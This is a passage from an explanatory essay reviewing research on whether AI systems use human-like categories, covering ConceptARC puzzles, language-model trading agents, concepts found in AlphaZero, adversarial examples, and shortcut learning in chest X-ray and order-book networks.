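A shortcut that works on one test grid may fail on another, so more test grids should show more clearly whether a model has found the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand to make sure the examples were enough to work out the rule.

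Of the eight models tested, all with public weights, the best was Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, so in about 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong.

Such mixed results can occur even when a solver has the right rule, because it can still slip when writing out a large grid. A solver who slips on 5% of grids would get all ten in a puzzle right only about 60% of the time. But slips alone cannot easily explain Qwen's results. A model that knew every rule and slipped on 14% of grids would solve about 23% of the puzzles completely, as Qwen did, but it would get 86% of the grids right, and Qwen got only 63% right. Qwen probably used a partial rule or a shortcut in many puzzles.

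The puzzles seem solvable, since at least one model solved all ten grids in 68.88% of them. The number of examples also matters. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved only 2% of the puzzles completely. With 24 examples of each, it solved 58.3%. With three examples, it had evidently learned rules that covered only some of the cases.

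Qwen did well when the rule depended on position, solving 83% of the test grids for puzzles about the centre of the grid. It solved only 36% for "same or different" and 33% for counting. The counting score may be low partly because these puzzles show the count in an unusual way, as coloured stripes laid over the original grid.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent puzzles. They compared puzzles in sets of three, in which the second required the same operation as the first, such as recolouring or removing objects, and the third required a different one. In one of Qwen's middle layers, the first puzzle's representation was closer to the second's than to the third's 73.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they grouped the puzzles by concept instead, the figure was 64.5%. The model's representations therefore reflect the operation more than the concept, such as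 "inside", that determines which objects it applies to. They did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed, so we don't know whether the model relies on this grouping.

All eight models were fairly small, with at most 120 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

### Jagged intelligence

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how language models can solve very hard problems but fail at very easy ones. Two popular examples of the easy problems are reading a clock with hands and answering a question about a car wash.

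A model may explain that the short hand of a clock shows the hour, then misread the time in a photograph of one. Models made a similar mistake on the image version of ConceptARC, where they often stated the right rule but misread the grid. The clock error may have more to do with vision than with the category of time.

In the car-wash question, someone wants to wash her car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. She has to drive, because the car needs to be there. Some chatbots have recommended walking because the distance is short. This is a clearer case of a model not using a category it has, because the question contains nothing to misread and a model that gets it wrong can usually explain what a car wash does. In most travel questions, a short distance is a good reason to recommend walking, but the purpose of this trip requires taking the car.

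But we can't judge how good a model is from one question. The model's answer may change between attempts, and once a question becomes famous, the correct answer can enter the training data of later models. A newer model that answers "drive" may have learned about this question without getting better at similar ones. A fairer test would use many variations, such as taking a bicycle to a repair shop or a book back to the library, and count how often the model gets all of them right.

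Models can also improve very quickly on this kind of puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI's own table from September 2026 gives 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. After this rise, it is no longer reasonable to claim that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. The error rates of the older models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are a poor guide to current ones.

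However, the rise doesn't show which rules the models used. In a small experiment with GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "#" and changed nothing else. On ARC-AGI-2, the model's score fell from 22.5% to 16.8% in one run and from 23.5% to 13.5% in another. On the original ARC puzzles, it fell by about 14 points in both runs. They suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to digits. The symbols may also be harder to process, and the experiment covered only one model. Running the same test on a model that scores 95% would show how much of its success depends on the format.

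### Alpha and beta

The order-book networks forecast prices for the next few seconds without any information about what a company sells. A language model can explain what the company sells, how it makes money and why its shares might rise, and researchers have tested whether this ability helps it trade.

A profit alone can't answer this question, because almost anyone who holds shares makes money when the whole market rises. Investors therefore divide a return into two parts. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the part of the return that such movements don't explain:

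portfolio return − safe return = alpha + beta · (market return − safe return) + random variation.

The safe return is what short-term government debt pays. Suppose it is 4% and the market returns 14%. A portfolio with a beta of 0.9 should earn about 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13%. If it earns 13.5%, the estimated alpha is half a percentage point. A trader who earns 13% with this portfolio has shown no skill, because anyone could have earned the same from an index fund and some cash.

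Another problem with tests on past data is look-ahead, which occurs when a trader receives information that did not exist at the time of the decision. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, demonstrates the effect with a simple rule that buys a share after good news about the company's earnings and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. When Wang released each headline at its real time and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

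A language model may also have memorized what happened. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of language-model traders. None fully reported how it handled the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, or the selection of the best settings after the fact. The studies therefore don't give enough evidence to support the profits they report, though those profits may still be real.

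### A test without look-ahead

Wang's own test gave six language models a simulated $100,000 to trade 56 large American shares. It covered 721 trading days across the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and a rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, a model received prices, common market indicators and recent headlines, and chose what to buy and sell. Its orders went through at the next day's opening price, with realistic trading costs. In some runs, Wang hid company names and dates to make it harder for the models to rely on memory.

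None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha after Wang allowed for the market as a whole and three common styles of investing, such as favouring shares that have recently risen. In the median run, these factors accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector on the same day. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected of a trader without skill.

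The models that traded regularly did use the news, at least in the sense that they bought the shares with the most positive headlines. But the headlines had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. In further runs with two of the models, removing the headlines did not reduce their profits.

These results do not rule out a small edge. Returns vary so much that two runs of the same model, with only the random seed changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The test also did not include the largest models available.

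The models' lack of a trading edge also isn't good evidence that they fail to use the category "share". The price of a large company's shares already reflects what thousands of investors know about it, so even a person who understands the company well usually can't beat the market. To do so, a trader needs to know something that the price doesn't yet reflect, and a good explanation of the business rarely includes that.

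The models were much better at following a stated rule. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. So at least one model could recognise a type of market from a description and change its behaviour accordingly.

### Live trading

A live test avoids both look-ahead and memory, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models trade. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 language models manage portfolios for 50 days, in American shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Models that ranked highly on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, did not necessarily trade better. Yu and colleagues also report that some models made good use of live news, so some may have had an edge. Fifty days is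 too short to settle whether any did, and nobody can repeat the test on the same days with a newer model.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed far more traders. They work for the laboratory that built the two systems they studied, though their results are not flattering. In the first system, 3,505 accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. But each exchange of one currency for another cost 2.3%, so a trader could forecast well and still lose money.

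The second system had between 91 and 117 active traders at a time, and Barton and colleagues report on 69 days from June to August 2026. The traders bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets, and most used simulated money at live prices. Over the last four days, 41% of their 353 completed trades made money, compared with 50% of 16,009 trades by people on the same exchange. As a group, the traders would have lost money even without fees. But the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard and may have included better traders than average.

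These traders could borrow to make larger bets, which tests more directly whether a model uses what it states. With a leverage of 5, a trader who puts up $1,000 controls $5,000 of an asset, so a 20% fall wipes out the whole stake. Shortly before that point, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation. A careful trader would borrow less when prices are moving wildly. The models' median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the wildest markets, and liquidations were about six times as common in the wildest.

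Barton and colleagues asked the models to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. The models gave this figure for 45% of the positions they opened, but they bet just as much when they gave it as when they didn't. Liquidations were also more common when they gave it (5.8% compared with 1.2%), perhaps because they tended to do so before aggressive trades.

The models seem to be able to state this category but not use it. But leverage depended heavily on a risk setting that each user chose, so the models may have been following their users' instructions rather than ignoring their own calculations. A better test would let the models choose their own leverage and compare their choices with and without the calculation.

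## Could a system understand its task through categories that are not ours?

Most of the tests so far used categories that people already have, such as animal, atari or rhyme. When a system fails one of them, it is tempting to conclude that it does not understand its task. The inference has three steps:

1. The system fails to apply a certain human category.
2. Nobody could understand the task without that category.
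3. Therefore the system does not understand the task.

Researchers can measure whether a system fails a test of human categories, but they often just assume that failing means it lacks understanding. A blind birdwatcher who identifies birds by their song would fail any test that used photographs. Yet she can easily tell a chiffchaff from a willow warbler, which many sighted birdwatchers confuse because the two look alike. She groups birds in a way that the photographs don't test, and she may know the birds in her local wood better than most people who pass.

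### What a test score can hide

The first step can also go wrong, because a failed test doesn't always mean a missing ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone can do under suitable conditions, from performance, what they actually do when other factors interfere. (Task competence, as defined at the start, is a score, so it is closer to Chomsky's performance.) *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of people who can't read a page because their view of it is blocked, but who still have the ability to read.

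In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that a score may not reflect the underlying ability, because people and machines often take the test under different conditions. It also cites Hu and Frank, who showed that a task's extra demands can hide what a model can do. For example, the language models given ConceptARC puzzles as images often stated the right rule but misread the grid.

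A high score can be just as misleading. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network relied partly on whether a photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared next to the malignant lesions in its training data.

The second step has a similar weakness, since people tend to treat their own method as the only one when it may be one of several that would work. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that this bias can affect how researchers interpret their results. They found that feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, might not be necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks, although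 some researchers had suggested that it was.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that much skilled behaviour needs no understanding, and he called this "competence without comprehension". One of his examples is the termite mound, which can closely resemble Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona. Gaudí had plans he could explain, but termites build without a plan of the mound, through behaviour that natural selection accounts for.

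A high score doesn't show whether a network understands anything. Training could produce competence without understanding, as natural selection did in termites, but Gaudí was competent and understood what he was building. Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is itself made up of competences. On that view, a single missing category can't be what separates a system that understands from one that doesn't.

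### Unreliable, or only strange?

Mitchell bases her doubts about language models on how unreliably they generalise. One of her examples, from research at Apple, is a maths problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the originals.

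Newer models may handle such problems better, but the argument doesn't depend on this example. Although unfamiliar categories could explain why a model finds certain problems hard, they are a poor explanation for an answer that changes because of a detail irrelevant to the sum. Whatever categories such a model uses, they don't work reliably for this kind of problem.

Mitchell's conclusion is more modest than the three-step inference. She says that if these systems have internal models of the world, those models are "not like ours", which leaves open how good the models are.

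In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect AI systems to make odd mistakes. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. A "strange" intelligence can therefore be far better than people at some things and still make errors that few people would make. Neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high IQ score is strong evidence about the system's abilities elsewhere. They add that people fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

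The comparison with illusions is helpful, but people can often correct an illusion. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them with a ruler. KataGo's closest equivalent is its search, which often failed to correct the network's mistake about ring-shaped groups.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument concerns only the step from one failure to a verdict on general intelligence, so it does not let "strange" excuse every failure. A failure still counts against a system at the task where it happens. KataGo's mistake about rings loses games of Go, so it is a mistake by the standard KataGo trained on, however unusual its categories may be.

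### What the dominoes leave out

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system may fall short of human understanding even if it has our categories for the objects in its world and can predict what they will do. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which chains of self-righting dominoes form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one particular domino never falls.

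Suppose a machine built from dominoes tests whether 641 is prime, and one domino falls only if the machine finds a divisor. We could use a world model that tracks every domino to explain that this one stayed up because none of its neighbours fell, and that those stayed up for similar reasons. The more useful explanation is that 641 is prime, but a list of which dominoes are standing doesn't include that fact.

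Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about mathematical proofs. A reader can check that every step is valid without knowing why the steps come in that order or which one contains the main idea. Similarly, a student may picture Niels Bohr's atom, with electrons jumping between fixed orbits, but not know that Bohr proposed it to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One could reply that a world model can include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any abstraction they like, no example could count against the theory, and all of the explanation would come from the added states. This is a fair objection to the theory in general, but researchers can still test whether a particular network represents primality. They could edit the suspected representation, as Li and colleagues did with representations of Othello boards, and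 see whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change.

Gupta and Pruthi's examples show that tracking the right objects may not be enough for understanding. The examples don't show that a system needs the same categories as people, and Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Like KataGo, it combines a network with search and plays far better than any person. If its network contains human chess concepts, it can't have copied them from people.

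In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for such concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some were simple, such as whether a player has two bishops (1 if so, 0 if not). Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety.

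For most concepts, the researchers trained each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero so that it could not compute a complicated concept itself. They repeated this for every layer of the network and many stages of its training. As baselines, they trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels.

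Probes had difficulty detecting many concepts until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, their accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off about halfway through the network. An earlier and longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), reports that by 64,000 steps a probe at the tenth layer accounted for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network was calculating at least one move ahead even without its search.

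The match with human concepts was incomplete. Probes could barely read some concepts, many of which involved pawns. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder. AlphaZero may have started evaluating threats differently, or it may have stored the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score differed most from the actual score. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore captures like this because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end, while AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through one. A researcher who looked only at the size of the errors might have concluded that the network had learned Stockfish's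 concept badly.

As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe may also have found something that merely goes together with a concept such as king safety.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes of this kind can find only the concepts a researcher thinks to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have.

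They started with AlphaZero's search. For a given position, they took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights **v** that satisfied

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the network's internal values along a preferred and a rejected continuation. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero. The result is a candidate for whatever the better continuation has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

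Most of the candidates were of little use, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. It learned much more from the illustrative positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that this filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's representations of its own games better than those of human games.

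One concept that survived involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In an example position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them.

Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages come from the preprint, and the number of puzzles per stage is calculated from its totals.

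| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Altogether, the number of correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. This is encouraging, but the individual gains were only five, three, two and one puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the final ones may have been easier for some players.

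The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. In Chomsky's terms, the grandmasters' performance may have fallen short of their competence.

The study is good evidence that a system can have useful categories that experts lack. These categories often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, so they weren't entirely alien. The first filter also removed concepts that were hard to teach to another network, so AlphaZero may have others that no grandmaster could learn.

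Go players may also have learned from machines. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. By this measure, professionals now play more like strong programs than they used to. But the change began after 2008, well before the program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation.

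### Patterns that people cannot see

Grandmasters could often follow AlphaZero's ideas once they saw the moves, but image networks can use patterns that people can't see. Researchers can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a network labels it a cat. They call such a picture an adversarial example, and critics have often taken these pictures as proof that networks never learned what a dog is.

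Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations contain real information about the label. They call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label well but tiny changes to the picture can reverse it. Their main experiment worked roughly as follows:

1. Alter a photograph of a dog until a trained network labels it a cat.
2. Record "cat" as its correct label, and do the same with many other pictures and labels.
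3. Train a new network on these pictures.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

The training pictures look mislabelled to a person, and nobody could learn from them what a cat looks like. But the new network did well on ordinary photographs. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, because nothing else in the pictures connected the label "cat" with real cats.

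In one version of the experiment, the new labels were unrelated to what the pictures visibly showed. In another, the visible contents correlated with the new labels, but in a way that was wrong for ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that the networks could learn the non-robust features even then.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a network fooled by an adversarial example is responding reasonably, though by an alien process. The experiment does show that the network is responding to something real. But Clever Hans also responded consistently to a real cue that onlookers couldn't see, and he had not learned arithmetic. Non-robust features predict labels on new photographs of the same kind, but they fail when someone makes a tiny change to the image that doesn't alter the animal. They are better evidence that the network uses an unfamiliar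 proxy for dogs than that it understands dogs in an unfamiliar way.

Other researchers have questioned how much the experiment explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) starts from the idea that a network should be able to learn good representations from non-robust features alone if they are as useful as ordinary ones. It disputes that they are real features in this sense. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that non-robust features exist but argues that some adversarial examples don't use them. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular network's weights. A strange error may therefore come from a pattern that people can't see, or only from a blind spot of this kind.

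### Telling a foreign category from a missing one

Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with 99% accuracy, but its representations don't group them by species as a botanist would. The network may have learned another sound way to group mushrooms, or it may be relying on the white supermarket trays that appear in most of its training photographs of edible ones.

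The first test is to put poisonous mushrooms in white trays and edible ones on the forest floor. If the network gets most of them wrong, it was relying on the trays. If it still gets them right, the next test uses species that were not in the training data. A network that passes both tests probably has a useful grouping of its own, even if it can't tell one species from another.

These tests work because whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on how anyone classifies it. Chess is similar, since the rules decide who wins. A network that arranges pictures by similarity is much harder to test, because the only standard may be what people consider similar. If so, calling its categories foreign means little more than that its groupings differ from people's.

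Changing a network's internal values can provide further evidence that it uses a concept. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the values associated with a known strategic theme in AlphaZero's network, the network solved more puzzles on that theme.

A foreign category may have no name, so nobody can list its members to test the system against, but a person can still try to learn it. In the mushroom example, a person could study how the network sorts a few hundred mushrooms, work out a rule, and apply it to species new to both the person and the network. If the rule picks out the poisonous ones, the network's grouping contains real knowledge about mushrooms. If nobody can find a rule, it remains unclear whether the grouping is too complicated for people to learn or doesn't exist.

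## What happens when such a system leaves its training domain?

A network that recognises edible mushrooms by their supermarket trays does well in a supermarket but badly in a forest. Almost any system does worse on unfamiliar data, even if it has learned the right categories, but a missing category can make the drop much larger and harder to notice.

### The patients without a tube

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around a lung that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often drain the air through a tube in the chest, and in one large public collection, many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show such a tube. A network trained on this collection may therefore learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the leak.

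Suppose 80% of pneumothorax patients in the training hospital have a chest tube, and nobody else does. A network that detects only chest tubes finds 80% of the cases and raises no false alarms. If an emergency department then uses it on people who have just arrived and don't have tubes yet, it misses every case.

Another network that really can recognise the leak may find only 65% of cases if the emergency department's X-rays are blurrier than the ones it learned from. But its misses will be scattered, so a second X-ray will catch some of them. The errors of the network that detects tubes all fall on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis, and a second X-ray won't help. Neither will a second network if it learned the same thing from the same pictures.

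The tube network would also seem confident. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax has no tube, just like the thousands of healthy people in the training data, so the network gives the condition a very low probability. KataGo was similarly confident for most of the ring games that it lost.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of Indiana hospitals. They trained one network on NIH patients, one on Mount Sinai patients and one on both, then tested all three on new patients.

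The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
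| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did worse on X-rays from each other's hospitals than on those from their own. Their scores on the Indiana X-rays were also lower, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled patients because it could tell the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Despite its larger and more varied training data, on Mount Sinai patients alone it scored almost the same as the network trained only there, and on NIH patients alone it scored slightly lower than the NIH network.

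We can work out how much the hospital alone is worth. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data and 20.1% of the other X-rays. If a rule gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one, and we count ties as half, then

AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.857.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test patients. It never looks at a lung.

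Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the small metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

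To test whether networks exploit such differences, researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of pneumonia cases, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
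| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the hospital became a better predictor, the score rose for patients from the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The individual Indiana figures are uncertain because there were few cases, but the gap between the last two columns was statistically significant in every row except the first.

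The probabilities were even less reliable than the rankings. When the Mount Sinai network was tested on NIH patients, the true frequency of pneumonia rose only about a twentieth as fast as the predicted probability. When the NIH network was tested on Mount Sinai patients, it rose about ten times as fast. Even a network that interpreted the lungs perfectly would have shown some of this inaccuracy, because pneumonia was much rarer at the NIH. The labels also differed, since Mount Sinai's included cases in which a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

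### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

The pandemic produced a more extreme version of the same problem. Many researchers trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many taken from scientific articles. The other images were the NIH's X-rays, the latest of which was from 2015.

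DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that seemed safer, in which both kinds of X-ray came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on new X-rays from the training sources, but on the other dataset it was only 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. Simpler networks did no better, and counting only the patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not improve the results.

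DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the clues the networks had used by making saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. The maps sometimes picked out the lungs, but also the left–right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders.

A map of this kind only suggests a cause, so they tested the markers by swapping them between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one. For the healthy X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. For the COVID-19 X-ray, the probability fell only from 99.995% to about 98.7%, so that image evidently contained other clues.

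DeGrave and colleagues trained these networks themselves, following published instructions, because the designers had seldom released the originals. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of them and found that the choice of network made little difference, while better data made a lot. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays both with and without the disease, so that the hospital is no longer a clue to the diagnosis.

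Performance can also drop within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from a single institution. The network had trained on part of the first set, which ran to February 2021, and scored 0.76 on that set. It scored 0.67 on the second set, which ran to January 2022.

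*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models, and adds that more data does not necessarily help. However, most of these results come from small networks, and some come from unusually bad data. The network in Zech and colleagues' study has about seven million parameters, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a system a hospital might buy today makes errors.

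### Order books in other years and markets

Order-book networks have also scored lower on newer data, though the best-known result is easy to misread. In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt 15 network designs, including DeepLOB, all previously tested on FI-2010, a public collection of order books from five Finnish companies over ten days in June 2010. They repeated those tests, then ran new ones using six American shares over ten days in July 2021 and another ten in February 2022, when the Ukraine crisis had made prices more volatile.

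The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for some of the designs. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Design | Its designers' figure | FI-2010, repeated | July 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepLOB | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| TransLOB | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| MLP (a basic network) | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |

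Prata and colleagues could not reproduce TransLOB's published score on the same Finnish data, so the model lost most of its lead even without a change in the market. They had to search for the settings of some models themselves, and a better search might have raised some of the scores.

Prata and colleagues conclude that the designs generalise poorly. But they retrained every network on the American shares before testing it, so the drop in performance doesn't show what happens when a trained network moves to an unfamiliar market. The American market may be harder to forecast, or years of work on one small dataset may have produced designs that suited that dataset. They consider both explanations likely. The basic network, which nobody had refined in this way, did better on the American shares than on the Finnish ones.

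They also combined all 15 networks in a weighted vote. In July 2021 the vote scored 55.5, well below the best single network. They attribute this to how often the networks agreed; a vote helps most when its members make different mistakes.

Some scores in this field may reflect how researchers define the right answer. DeepLOB's designers compared the average of the last *k* mid-prices with the average of the next *k*. Suppose the last 20 mid-prices are ten at $80.00 followed by ten at $80.01, an average of $80.005. If the price then stays at $80.01, the next average is $80.01, and with a small enough threshold the right answer is "up" even though the price has stopped moving. In *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024), a deep network was right 65.9% of the time on a smoothed target like this one, compared with 64.8% for a naive rule based on the latest known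 value.

Other studies do test trained networks under new conditions. *Painting the market* (2025) describes a system that generates order books. A version trained on Google's stock imitated Intel's order books badly, and did worse on most measures than a version trained on Intel's, which also did poorly. By contrast, Sirignano and Cont's forecasting network, which had trained on hundreds of stocks rather than one, worked well on companies that were not in its training data.

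Acero (2026) offers some support for this explanation in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* He trained networks on simulated markets whose settings he knew. More data of the same kind soon stopped helping, but training on a wider variety of market conditions made the networks perform better in markets that were not in their training data. A linear probe could also recover the current market conditions from the networks' representations. So a network can learn a category like "calm market" or "rising market" from orders alone, at least in a simulation where the training data include enough contrasts.

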